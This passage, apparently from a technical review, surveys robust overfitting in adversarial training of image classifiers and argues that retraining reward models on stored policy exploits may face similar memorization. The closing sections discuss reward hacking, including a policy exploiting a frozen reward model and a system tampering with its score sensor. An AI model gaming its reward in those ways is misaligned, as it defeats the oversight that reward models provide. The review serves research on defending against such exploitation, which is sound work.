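On CIFAR-10, the median lost about one point between its best and last checkpoints, while weight averaging lost 3 and SEAT almost 7. On CIFAR-100, the median lost 3 points. The improvement over plain training is probably exaggerated, because the plain baseline is suspiciously weak. Wu and colleagues got 52.6% under the same attacks with the same network design.

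Comparing the kinds of average is more useful, though Hu and colleagues describe their weight-averaging baseline first as an exponential moving average and later as an equal weighting of all checkpoints. If the second description is right, it would help explain why SEAT declined more, since SEAT gives the most weight to the latest and most overfitted checkpoints.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

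Averaging leaves the training process alone and changes only which weights developers keep. Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues introduced, changes the training itself. Besides altering the images to make the network fail, it alters the network's weights. The idea is that a network whose loss stays low when its weights shift slightly should also do better on new images. The training objective becomes

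$$\min_{w} \; \max_{v \in V} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{d \in T} \; L\big(w + v;\; x_i + d,\; y_i\big)$$

where v is the change to the weights and V is the set of changes allowed. The limit is relative to each layer, so the length of v in a layer may be at most a fraction γ of the length of that layer's weights. Wu and colleagues mostly set γ to 0.005 or 0.01. Each alteration of an image affects only that image, but a single v has to raise the average loss over the whole batch.

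One training step runs as follows:

1. Attack the images in the batch with ten-step PGD, using the current weights w.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch's loss with respect to the weights, and take one step v in the direction that raises the loss, up to the limit.
3. Compute the gradient again at the altered weights w + v.
4. Apply that gradient as an ordinary update, and remove v.

For example, take a layer with weights (3, 4), a vector of length 5. With γ at 0.01, v can be up to 0.05 long, so it might be (0.03, −0.04), which makes the altered weights (3.03, 3.96). Suppose the gradient there is (1, −2) and the learning rate is 0.1. The program applies the update to the original weights, giving (2.9, 4.2), so the perturbation only affects where the gradient is measured.

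The extra step adds about 8% to the training time. On CIFAR-10, under the l-infinity limit, it raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy at the last checkpoint from 44.4% to 54.7%. Plain training reached only 52.8% at its best, so a network trained to the end with weight perturbation beat an early-stopped one without it. Results in other settings, all under 20-step PGD, were similar:

| Dataset | Threat model | Plain, best | Plain, last | With weight perturbation, best | With weight perturbation, last |
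|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | l-infinity | 53.4% | 44.5% | 59.1% | 55.9% |
| SVHN | l2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 72.6% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 69.2% | 65.9% | 72.7% | 72.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity | 27.2% | 20.8% | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | l2 | 41.3% | 35.3% | 45.6% | 44.7% |

With weight perturbation, the decline in robustness nearly vanished on the two CIFAR datasets but not on SVHN. Under the l2 limit on SVHN, the network trained with weight perturbation lost more robustness after its peak than the network trained without it, although it remained more robust overall.

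The gains were smaller under AutoAttack. On a Wide ResNet, weight perturbation added 1.4 points to plain PGD training and 3.1 to TRADES, but only 0.5 to a method that already used extra images.

The direction of the perturbation matters. Random changes to the weights did not noticeably improve robustness at any size. Large random changes made the network hard to train, as did adversarial changes with γ at 0.02. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) criticizes the method for having no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation, so developers have to find it by trial and error.

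### More training images

Overfitting usually means a model has too little data, so the most direct remedy is to supply more. For CIFAR-10, the extra images usually came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger collection of small photographs. Gowal and colleagues scored these images with an ordinary classifier, took the highest-scoring ones for each of the ten classes, and used the classifier's predictions as labels. Robust accuracy was 57.3% with 200,000 extra images, 59.1% with 500,000, and 58.9% with a million.

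They suggest that the last images added were less relevant to the ten classes. The drop from half a million to a million images is no larger than the usual variation between runs, so it may be chance, but the second half-million clearly didn't help. Raising the extra images' share of each batch from 50% to 70% added almost a point.

Adding enough new images removes robust overfitting on the usual schedules. Rebuffi and colleagues found that the decline disappeared completely when they added 500,000 images, and weight averaging still improved the result. The smoothed curve was also nearly flat in the semi-supervised run by Rice and colleagues.

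Half of each batch in that run came from CIFAR-10, so over 200 epochs the network trained on each original image about 200 times, as often as in a standard run, but on each extra image only about 20 times. Repeating the original images 200 times is therefore not enough to cause the decline if the network also trains on many others. These runs were too short to show whether the decline would return after ten times as many passes over the larger set.

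Robust test accuracy can also stay flat during training without being high. Gowal and colleagues' network, trained with half a million extra images, still misclassified about 41% of the attacked test images.

Retraining a reward model in rounds also adds new data, so in this respect it is more like training on extra images than making repeated passes over a fixed set. But the extra images belonged to the same ten classes and faced the same kind of attack, while a policy may switch to a kind of exploit that no earlier round contained.

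### Generated images and the best results so far

The extra images can be generated instead of photographed. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) generated them with a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. The model was trained only on CIFAR-10's training images, so they used no outside data. Adding the generated images raised robust accuracy to 63.6%, or 64.2% with CutMix. The best network trained with extra photographs had reached 65.9%.

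They explain the benefit by comparing how different kinds of new images relate to the training and test images. Images made with mixup, cutout or CutMix tend to resemble particular training images. The extra photographs were about as likely to resemble a test image as a training image, as one would want from new data. Generated images can also add this kind of variety, which cutting and blending existing images cannot.

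Better generators and larger networks brought further gains. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 70.7% robust accuracy for a network that Wang et al. published in 2023, trained on images from a newer diffusion model. Bartoldson et al. (2024) studied how robustness grows with network size and the amount of generated data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarizes their results as showing that robustness levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people. That figure is a projection, and no network has come close to it. Higher-quality generated images also make training more efficient, while poor ones limit what a larger dataset can achieve.

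The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 under AutoAttack or a nearly equivalent set of attacks. The networks differ in size, so the remedies don't account for all of the improvement.

| Method | Year | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training with early stopping (Rice and colleagues) | 2020 | 53.4% |
| TRADES with weight perturbation (Wu and colleagues) | 2020 | 56.2% |
| TRADES with weight averaging (Gowal and colleagues) | 2020 | 57.2% |
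| The same with extra photographs (Gowal and colleagues) | 2020 | 65.9% |
| CutMix with weight averaging (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 2021 | 60.1% |
| CutMix, weight averaging and generated images (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 2021 | 64.2% |
| Newer generated images (Wang et al.) | 2023 | 70.7% |
| MeanSparse (Amini et al.) | 2024 | 75.3% |

The last figure was still the highest in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison, which covers only networks from 2024 or earlier. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks Bartoldson et al.'s network first, but that network also dates from 2024 and has the same basic design as Amini et al.'s. The record on this benchmark therefore seems to have stood for about two years.

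## Theory and diagnostic studies: why robust overfitting happens

Researchers disagree about what causes robust overfitting. Some blame hard training images, whose labels may no longer be right after the images are attacked, while others blame images that are already easy for the network. Other proposed causes are the shape of the loss around the trained weights, a shortage of data, and the interaction between the learning rate and the noise in training. Most successful remedies are consistent with several of these explanations, so experiments that remove or change one suspected cause at a time are more informative.

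### Memorizing hard examples

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* that standard training labels, which assign each image to one class with complete certainty, suit some attacked images badly. A photograph may lie close to the boundary between two classes, and an attack can push it closer. A good classifier would be unsure about the result, but the training loss still penalizes uncertainty. On their account, the network learns the easier images first and memorizes the hard ones after the learning rate drops, and this memorization makes it less robust on new images. The label-noise explanation from Dong, Liu and Shang is closely related.

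Dong, Xu and colleagues tested whether a network can memorize attacked images by replacing every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. The new labels had no relation to the images, so the network could reduce its training error only by memorizing. A Wide ResNet trained with TRADES still predicted the random labels for nearly 100% of the attacked training images. The same network trained with plain PGD failed to learn the labels.

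The difference comes from the order of learning. TRADES trains on unaltered images and adds a penalty when an attack changes the network's answer. The network memorized the unaltered images for about the first 25 epochs, and its robust accuracy rose only after that. Plain PGD training has no such stage, and its gradients change abruptly when the weights change slightly. When Dong, Xu and colleagues started with the loss on unaltered images and gradually shifted to the loss on attacked ones, PGD training memorized the random labels too. Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout had little effect on TRADES's ability to memorize.

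Networks have enough capacity to memorize wrongly labelled images under attack, but this doesn't prove that they lose robustness by doing so when the labels are real. Dong, Xu and colleagues offer two observations as evidence that they do. Robust overfitting did not occur at small attack radii, where the original label should still suit the altered image. Largely the same images were hard for two networks trained from different random starting points, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between their losses, so difficulty is mostly a property of the image. But an image can be hard because it is unusual, even if its label is suitable, and several other explanations fit the result at small radii equally well.

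Changing the training targets gives a more direct test. Dong, Xu and colleagues added a term that pulls the network's prediction for each image towards a running average of its earlier predictions, which lets it keep low confidence on hard images. With this term, a ResNet-18's robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell only from 55.8% at its best checkpoint to 54.8% at the end of training. Without it, robust accuracy fell from 52.6% to 44.9%. Label smoothing, which moves the same small amount of probability to the other classes for every image, still left a drop of 4.8 points. Letting the network be less confident about some images than others therefore seems to help. However, the term also makes the network fit easy images less closely, so it might work even if hard images weren't the problem.

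### Fitting examples that have become easy

In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) came close to the opposite conclusion by removing images from training. In one set of runs at radius 8/255, they removed high-loss images at epoch 100, just before robustness on the test images normally starts to fall, and it still fell. In another set, they removed low-loss images from the beginning, and the decline disappeared.

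In their later experiments on CIFAR-10, a loss counts as small if it is below 1.5. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so a loss of 1.5 means a probability of about 22%. Random guessing among ten classes would give a loss of 2.3. So the network has only partly learned to classify many small-loss images under attack. More of them become easy as training continues. According to *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022), the share of training images with a loss below 0.5 (a probability above about 61%) grew to more than 40% after the first learning-rate cut.

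Yu, Han and colleagues attribute the decline to the attack's limits staying fixed while the network becomes more robust. The attack eventually stops making some images difficult, and continuing to fit those images starts to harm robustness. They separated images whose loss was already small before the cut from those whose loss became small afterwards, and found that the second group caused most of the decline.

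They then kept every image in training but raised the loss on the easy ones, meaning those with small loss. One version multiplied the loss on these images, and another used adversarial weight perturbation computed only from them. The table shows robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | 20-step PGD, best | 20-step PGD, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
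| Plain adversarial training | 52.3% | 44.4% | 48.0% | 42.1% |
| Multiplied loss on easy images | 56.9% | 56.9% | 28.1% | 26.9% |
| Weight perturbation for easy images | 58.5% | 57.7% | 50.7% | 50.3% |

Multiplying the loss gave an almost perfectly flat result under PGD, but the resulting network did very badly under AutoAttack. The weight-perturbation version worked under both attacks, so it is better evidence that fitting easy images contributes to robust overfitting.

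In a follow-up study, *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of small-loss images from the effect of the alterations made to them. Removing these images from epoch 100 onwards greatly reduced the decline, but keeping them in training without attacking them did not. Yu, Shi and colleagues infer that the images are responsible, not the alterations. This inference may not hold, because the second run also trained the network on many unattacked images, which could itself reduce robustness.

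Their broader explanation concerns features, the patterns in an image that help predict its label. A feature may withstand attacks on the training images but fail under attacks on new ones. Attacks depend on the network's current behaviour, and as the network fits the training set, it treats training and new images more differently. Attacks on training images therefore become a worse guide to its weaknesses on new ones. This would explain why robust overfitting first worsens as the attack radius grows and then becomes milder. At a very large radius, the network can't fit even its training images well, so it treats the two sets more similarly.

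The same idea helps explain why two opposite treatments both work. Some methods give easy images less weight, which limits the influence of unreliable features. Yu, Han and colleagues instead increased the loss on easy images, which makes such features harder to learn. But Yu, Shi and colleagues define these features by their failure on new images, so the explanation is difficult to test separately from the decline itself. Small loss also isn't always harmful, since at small radii most training images have a small loss and robust overfitting does not occur.

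### Sharp minima

Another explanation concerns how much the loss rises when the network's weights change slightly. The weights lie in a flat minimum if the loss rises slowly and in a sharp minimum if it rises steeply. The weights that minimize loss on the training images are never quite the best ones for new images. This mismatch adds little to the loss on new images in a flat minimum, but can add a lot in a sharp one.

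Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured sharpness as

$$F(w) = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{d \in T} L(w+v;\; x+d,\; y)\Big] - \max_{d \in T} L(w;\; x+d,\; y)$$

averaged over test images. Here v is a random change to the weights, limited in each layer to half the length of that layer's weights. They attack the images again for every change v. If the robust loss is normally 1.5 and averages 2.7 after the random changes, F is 1.2. A second measure uses the most damaging change instead of the average one, with a much smaller limit of 0.075% of each layer's length.

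Limits relative to the size of the weights matter because developers can rescale some networks without changing their predictions. Scaling one network up by a factor of two reduced the largest curvature of its loss (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives) from 1,990 to 505, and scaling it down by the same factor raised the curvature to 7,936. The network's robustness was the same each time. Relative measures like F do not depend on the scaling.

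During ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, F and robust loss on the test images rose together as soon as overfitting began. Across many training methods and settings, F had a correlation of 0.85 with robust test loss, compared with only 0.54 for sharpness in the most damaging direction. F also predicted test robustness when Stutz and colleagues measured it on training images, so the result doesn't depend on using the same images for both quantities. *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) also found that the loss was sharper at the last checkpoint than at the best one.

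The table gives some of Stutz and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 at the end of training, with robust error under AutoAttack.

| Method | Robust error, test images | Robust error, training images | Sharpness F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 62.8% | 10.7% | 1.21 |
| Smoother activation function (SiLU) | 60.0% | 5.6% | 1.71 |
| Entropy-SGD, which seeks flat minima | 58.6% | 46.1% | 0.28 |
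| TRADES | 56.7% | 15.8% | 0.57 |
| Random errors added to the labels | 56.2% | 30.0% | 0.33 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 54.3% | 43.1% | 0.35 |
| Extra unlabeled images | 48.9% | 43.2% | 0.32 |

The relationship has clear exceptions. Entropy-SGD found the flattest minimum of these methods but was only moderately robust, while the network with SiLU was sharper than the plain one but slightly more robust. Most of the flat networks also fit their training images much less closely, so it is hard to say whether flatness improved robustness or whether fitting less caused both. TRADES is a partial exception to this looser fit, since it was flatter than plain training with only a slightly higher training error.

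Stutz and colleagues found that sharpness in random directions correlates best with robustness, but in Wu and colleagues' weight perturbation experiments, only weight changes chosen to raise the loss helped. Sharpness is a good sign that a network has overfitted, but the evidence that it causes the loss of robustness is weaker.

### Too little data

A network may also lose robustness because its training set is too small to teach it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robustness can require far more examples than ordinary accuracy. Their Gaussian model has two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each example is a list of D values,

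$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z$$

where y is the label, θ a fixed pattern, z random Gaussian noise and σ the size of the noise. For simplicity, suppose every entry of θ is +1 or −1. An attacker can move each value of x by up to ε. If σ grows in proportion to the fourth root of D, a single training example can be enough for high accuracy on unaltered inputs. But no learning method can produce a robust classifier with fewer than about

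$$n = c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2 \sqrt{D}}{\log D}$$

examples, where c is a constant.

A simple classifier shows where the extra requirement comes from. It multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results to get a list of weights w, and classifies a new input by the sign of its dot product with w. The weights contain the true pattern plus leftover noise. This noise has little effect on an unaltered input, but it increases the sum of the absolute weights, and an attack on every input value at once lowers the score by ε times that sum.

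Suppose D is 10,000, σ is 5 and ε is 0.5. With one training example, the absolute weights average about 4.1. A new input typically scores 10,000 in the right direction, but an attack can reduce that by about 20,000. The classifier therefore gets about 0.004% of unaltered inputs wrong and nearly all attacked ones. Averaging ten examples brings the absolute weights down to about 1.5, so an attack removes only about 7,500 and the error on attacked inputs falls to about 0.4%. If D were a hundred times larger and σ increased accordingly, one example would still be enough for ordinary accuracy, but robustness would require about ten times as many examples as before.

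This result fits the finding that half a million extra images removed the decline on CIFAR-10. It also helps explain how a network can keep improving on unaltered images while losing robustness. But the result concerns what any learning method can achieve with a given number of examples, not how one network changes over time. In Zhang, Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gap between training and test robustness stayed near zero for 100 epochs and grew only after the learning-rate cut. Since the amount of data stayed the same throughout, a shortage of data can't explain why the gap grew when it did.

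Adversarial training can reduce robustness when data is scarce. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) analysed a linear classifier with fewer training examples than input values. One input value determines the label, the rest are noise, and the attack changes only the informative value. They proved that in this setting, training with a larger attack radius makes the final classifier less robust.

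In their model, the informative value is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other. Attacks during training move the two classes closer together along that value, so the classifier's weight on it falls in proportion to r − 2ε, where ε is the training radius. The weight on the noise doesn't shrink in the same way. With r at 12, a training radius of 4.5 cuts the first weight from 12 to 3, relative to the same amount of noise. Clarysse and colleagues also found that adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training on small subsets of CIFAR-10 when the attack covered a 2-by-2-pixel square with a black mask. With more images, adversarial training gave the lower robust error.

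Those experiments show how training against attacks can push a model towards accidental features of a small dataset. They don't reproduce robust overfitting, because they compare two training methods rather than early and late checkpoints, and they use masks that hide part of an object rather than faint changes to every pixel.

### Learning dynamics

The timing of the decline is central to the account by Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* Training picks images in random batches, so its weights fluctuate. Xu and Zhang treat the weights at each point in training as one draw from a cloud of possible weights. They then derive an upper bound on the average robust loss of that cloud on new data. The bound includes the loss on training images, terms for how far the centre of the cloud lies from a reference point, and a penalty for how far the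 cloud has moved from a fixed starting distribution. The part that changes most informatively is

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_i \lambda_i s_i^2$$

where λ_i is the curvature of the loss in direction i and s_i² is the variance of the weights in that direction. The term is large when the weights fluctuate in directions where the loss is steep. Once training has settled at a given learning rate,

$$\lambda_i s_i^2 = \frac{\eta}{1-\kappa} \cdot \frac{\gamma_i}{2 - \eta \lambda_i/(1+\kappa)}$$

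Here η is the learning rate, γ_i is the variance of the gradient from batch to batch, and κ is the momentum, which sets how much of each update carries over to the next.

Training remains stable only while the curvature stays below 2(1 + κ)/η. With the usual momentum of κ = 0.9, that limit is 38 at a learning rate of η = 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. A high learning rate keeps the network out of sharp regions, and each cut to the rate lets it move into sharper ones. This gives a reason for the threshold that Rice and colleagues suspected. It also fits their SVHN runs, which started at 0.01 and began to overfit before any cut.

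According to Xu and Zhang, the tenfold learning-rate cut at epoch 100 has two successive effects. At first the curvature and gradient noise hardly change, so the cut reduces the term about tenfold, and robust test error drops. The network then moves into sharper regions. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the largest curvature rose about fourfold and the gradient noise about twofold between epochs 100 and 150, while the term and robust test error both rose again. In ordinary training, by contrast, both curvature and noise fell almost to zero after the second cut.

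Adversarial weight perturbation limited the growth of curvature and noise, which may be why it reduces robust overfitting. But Xu and Zhang think it may penalize curvature too broadly. They argue, with a supporting proof, that a network can't reach a low adversarial training loss without high curvature in at least a few directions, which it needs to represent robust features. Weight perturbation penalizes those directions too and leaves the training loss high. Xu and Zhang suggest a more selective penalty as future work.

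Of all the explanations, this one best accounts for the sudden improvement and slower decline after the cut. But Xu and Zhang estimate the terms in at most the 20 steepest directions of a network with millions of weights, and they leave the training loss and some other terms out of the comparison. They can therefore show that the term rises along with test error, but not that it accounts for the size of the rise. In the formula for settled training, curvature partly cancels out because the weights vary less in steeper directions. Until curvature approaches the stability limit, most of the growth in the term must therefore come from gradient noise.

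Stutz and colleagues found no correlation between the largest curvature and robustness, and rescaling a network alone changed that curvature almost sixteenfold. Xu and Zhang follow curvature within a single training run, which avoids comparing differently scaled networks, but the size of the weights can also change during a run.

### When fitting the training data does no harm

The 2026 proof for vision transformers mentioned earlier describes a harmless kind of fitting, which statisticians call benign overfitting. Zhang, Ding and colleagues study images made of several patches. One patch contains a signal that determines the class, and the others contain random noise. The result depends on the number of training images N, the attack radius τ for each patch, the length of the signal ‖μ‖, and the signal-to-noise ratio

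$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma \sqrt{D}}$$

where D is now the number of values in a patch and σ the size of the noise in each value.

For small attack radii, fitting is harmless if N × SNR² is above some constant, so halving the signal-to-noise ratio quadruples the number of images needed. At moderate radii, the attack prevents the transformer's attention mechanism from learning which patch matters, so the network weighs all patches about equally. The network can still be robust, but the required N × SNR² is larger, in inverse proportion to the target training loss, and training takes longer by a factor equal to the number of patches.

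In both cases, the robust test error is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-C\, D\, \mathrm{SNR}^2 \big(1 - \tau/\|\mu\|\big)^2\Big)$$

for some constant C. Setting τ to zero gives the bound on ordinary test error. If that bound is 0.01%, an attack radius of half the signal's length raises it to 10%, because the exponent shrinks to a quarter. Once the radius equals or exceeds the length of the signal, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

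Tests on artificial data matched the predicted boundary. Zhang, Ding and colleagues trained networks on 2 to 22 images at signal-to-noise ratios (SNR) from 0.16 to 16, and those with a large enough N × SNR² were robust. The other networks kept fitting their training images without consistently becoming more robust. Experiments on standard image datasets with added noise gave similar results.

The theorem assumes that every label is correct. Its noise is in the irrelevant patches, and the signal patch always matches the class. So it doesn't contradict the claim that memorizing bad labels is harmful, and it doesn't cover human preference data, in which labelers often disagree. Zhang, Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Hao and Zhang in which some simpler regression models do become less robust by fitting noisy data.

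### Where the explanations disagree

The sharpest disagreement is over which images cause the decline. The network may be memorizing hard images with unsuitable labels, or it may be fitting easy images too closely. Removing the images responsible should reduce the decline, and the removal experiments by Yu, Han and colleagues support the second explanation.

One result from Dong, Xu and colleagues is evidence against the small-loss account. They tried co-teaching, in which two networks choose training images for each other and pass on those with a small loss, since their labels are more likely to be right. Robust accuracy then fell by only 0.8 points after its peak, compared with 7.7 for plain training, even though the networks kept the small-loss images. Co-teaching does change more than the selection of images, though, because each network depends on the other's choices throughout training.

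The two views may partly describe the same images at different times. In Yu, Han and colleagues' experiments, most of the decline came from images whose loss became small only after the learning-rate cut. Those images were harder for the network before the cut, and it could have made their loss small by memorizing them. The hardest images don't seem to be necessary for the decline, since removing large-loss images at epoch 100 didn't prevent it. Images of intermediate difficulty are therefore the most likely source, whether or not their labels are unsuitable.

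The sharpness and data-shortage explanations are easier to combine with either view. A shortage of data explains why there are accidental features to learn, and the learning-rate cut explains when the network starts to learn them. The evidence for data shortage is the strongest, because adding enough new images removes the decline. Sharpness is probably more a result of this process than a cause, since Entropy-SGD produced a very flat minimum without making the network especially robust.

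The role of bad labels is the least settled. In a useful experiment, people would judge whether the attacked versions of images that the network learns after the learning-rate cut still clearly belong to their labelled class. If most do, bad labels could explain only a small part of the decline.

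## The argument from classifiers to reward models, and how to test it

The main reason to suspect robust overfitting in reward models is that retraining them on known exploits resembles adversarial training. But the two differ in where the attacks come from, how hard they are to produce, and how often the model trains on each one. Some of these differences make memorization more likely and others make it less likely, so researchers can use the analogy to choose what to test but not to predict the result.

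### The original proposals

Dario Amodei and five co-authors suggested hardening reward functions in this way in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They described a learning system as the adversary of its own reward function, since it can score higher by exploiting any flaw. A fixed reward function can't respond, so they imagined a second agent that would search for situations in which the system expects a high reward but a person would give a low one. They warned that this agent would have to be more powerful, in some sense, than the system it checks. They also listed adversarial training as a possible defence for learned reward functions, but expected it to cover only some kinds of reward hacking. For example, it would not stop a system from tampering with the sensor that records its score.

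In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a version of this idea close to current practice. Developers would train agents to find weaknesses in the reward model, and a person would review the failures and add them to the feedback data. One reason was that when researchers froze a reward model for Atari games and trained a new agent against it, the reward model's score kept rising while the real game score collapsed.

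Leike and colleagues warned that even if the procedure worked, it might need more data than anyone could realistically collect. They noted that a lookup table would be enough to learn the correct reward function from unlimited data drawn from the right distribution. When data is limited, success depends on how well the reward model generalizes from the examples it has.

### Matching the parts

| Adversarial training of a classifier | Retraining of a reward model |
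|---|---|
| An image and its correct label | A prompt, two responses and a label for the better one |
| A small alteration of the image | An exploit |
| The threat model, such as an l-infinity ball | Every response the policy could write |
| PGD | A policy trained to earn a high score |
| An epoch | A round of retraining |
| Robust error on training images | The share of stored exploit pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly |
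| Robust error on new images | The same share for exploits on new prompts |

Most developers keep the Bradley-Terry loss when they retrain, and simply add exploit pairs to the ordinary comparisons. The objective is then

$$\min_{w} \; -\sum_{(x,a,b) \in C} \log \sigma\big(R_w(x,a) - R_w(x,b)\big) \; - \; \alpha \sum_{(x,g,e) \in E} \log \sigma\big(R_w(x,g) - R_w(x,e)\big)$$

Here w is the reward model's weights. C is the set of ordinary comparisons, in which a labeler preferred response a to response b. E is the set of exploit pairs, each with an ordinary response g and an exploit e for the same prompt. α sets how much the exploit pairs count, and it is 1 if developers add them without special weighting. Bukharin and colleagues choose each g from ordinary responses with above-average scores so that it is likely to be decent, although the exploit originally scored higher.

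Exploit pairs have a large influence on training until the model corrects their ranking. Suppose an exploit scores 3 points above the ordinary response. A small shift of the gap in the right direction reduces the loss by 0.95 times the size of the shift, compared with about 0.05 times for a pair that the model already ranks correctly by 3 points. The exploit pair therefore has about 20 times as much influence on the weights.

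Training also pushes a response's score toward an extreme if that response is rejected in every comparison. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of the first response with the second, but only one of the first with the third. Labelers prefer the first response to the second about 73% of the time, and their conflicting labels keep the estimated gap near its true value of 1. The single comparison with the third response has no conflicting labels, so the loss keeps falling as the estimated gap between the first and third responses grows without limit. That single label has a 27% chance of being wrong, and if it is, the fully trained reward model would rate the third response infinitely far above the first.

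Exploit pairs have no conflicting labels either, because the exploit is always the rejected response, however many pairs developers add. The training loss therefore pushes their scores towards extremes in the same way.

The model can correct the ranking in three ways, and the training loss can be equally low in each. Suppose all the stored exploits are answers without punctuation. With instance memorization, the retrained model gives low scores to those answers but still overrates unpunctuated answers to other prompts. With exploit-specific learning, it gives low scores to unpunctuated answers in general but still overrates other kinds of exploit, such as answers that just repeat the prompt. With general robustness, it also becomes less likely to overrate kinds of exploit that were not in its training data.

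### Differences that affect memorization

PGD computes a separate alteration for each image. Training a policy changes weights that affect its responses to every prompt, so the policy tends to develop one trick that works on many prompts. Examples of the same trick share a pattern, such as missing punctuation, that a reward model can learn. The reward model is therefore less likely to memorize individual instances and more likely to learn the specific exploit.

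PGD generates new altered images as the classifier trains, but the exploits used to retrain a reward model are texts that a policy found against an earlier version. These texts stay the same throughout retraining, which makes them easier to memorize. Finding new exploits after every update would take far too much compute. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, one search took about 192 GPU-hours, six times as many as training an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

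Ensemble adversarial training is therefore a closer parallel than PGD training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) compared two ImageNet classifiers. The first was trained only on single-step attacks against itself, and the second was trained partly on attacks against itself and partly on attacks against other networks with fixed weights. The second classifier's error was lower under the most damaging of 20 attacks transferred from networks that neither classifier had trained on (34.0%, compared with 40.8%), but higher under single-step attacks on the classifier itself (30.0%, compared with 26.6%). An attack that took a random step before the single step fooled both classifiers about equally often, and the first classifier got 64.8% of images wrong under that attack.

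Training on stored attacks thus helped against other attacks computed on different models, but not against stronger ones aimed at the finished classifier. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that resisting the stored attackers limits the error under a future attacker, provided that the future attacker isn't much stronger on average. A policy trained against the retrained reward model may well break that condition, because it adapts to the current scores. The experiments also didn't include attackers that repeatedly query their target, as a policy queries its reward model during training.

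Stored attacks computed on another network do have one advantage, because the classifier being trained can't weaken them. A classifier trained on single-step attacks against itself can learn to make those attacks weak instead of learning to resist strong ones, which Tramèr and colleagues compare to reward hacking.

Leike and colleagues note that nobody has a rigorous general definition of an adversarial alteration, and text has no obvious counterpart to the l-infinity ball. The KL penalty comes closest, but it doesn't rule out any particular response, so a policy can switch from an exploit that no longer works to one that looks nothing like it. The lack of a fixed limit has little effect on instance memorization, but it makes general robustness much harder to achieve.

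**Exploits have to be labeled.** A slightly altered photograph of a cat normally keeps its label, so the examples PGD produces need no new labels. For an exploit, someone has to judge whether the response is really poor. This need for labels was also an obstacle in Ziegler, Nix and colleagues' *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), which trained a classifier to detect story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Contractors wrote continuations that they believed described an injury and that the classifier rated as safe. When labelers reviewed the 1,492 continuations in the training set, they marked only 46% as injurious.

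Bukharin and colleagues avoid the cost of labelling by assuming that the exploit is always worse. Human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of their attacks on three leading reward models, so the assumption is usually but not always right. When labels are expensive, the set of exploits stays small, and a model is more likely to memorize it. Wrong labels also make memorization more likely, because a model can usually fit them only by memorizing them.

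Developers can enlarge a small set of examples by rewording them. Ziegler and colleagues used GPT-3 to generate 12,514 training paraphrases from the contractors' examples. Paraphrasing makes memorizing exact wording less useful, but it adds no new kinds of failure. Adding too many similar exploits may even do harm. Bukharin and colleagues suspect this happened when they added more than about 1,000 pairs.

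Rice and colleagues trained their classifier for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images, before its robustness began to fall. Bukharin and colleagues train their reward models for one epoch, and Wolf and colleagues for five. Fewer passes make memorization less likely but don't rule it out. Zhu and colleagues point to earlier evidence that a reward model's test loss can worsen after one epoch. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, describes "high memorisation" in reward models and a collapse in performance on a second pass through the same data. Cohere therefore trained its reward model on about 4 million lower-quality samples for one epoch and then on about 350,000 better ones. But in *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that training for more than one epoch can help, contrary to accepted practice. The number of safe passes evidently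 depends on the data and the model.

Rounds also differ from epochs because Wolf and colleagues start each new reward model from the same base model. When they pool the data, a comparison from the first round stays in the training set for all four rounds, but each reward model trains on it only five times. If they had continued from the previous round's weights, the fourth reward model would have trained on it 20 times. Restarting therefore makes memorization less likely. It also means that any decline over rounds would have to come from changes in the data, not from training one model for longer.

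Within a round, developers could miss a decline in robustness if they choose checkpoints with an ordinary test, just as the decline in Rice and colleagues' classifier didn't show up in its clean accuracy. Bukharin and colleagues choose their checkpoints by accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. To use early stopping for robustness, developers would have to test checkpoints on exploits from held-out prompts.

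### Measuring what a reward model has learned

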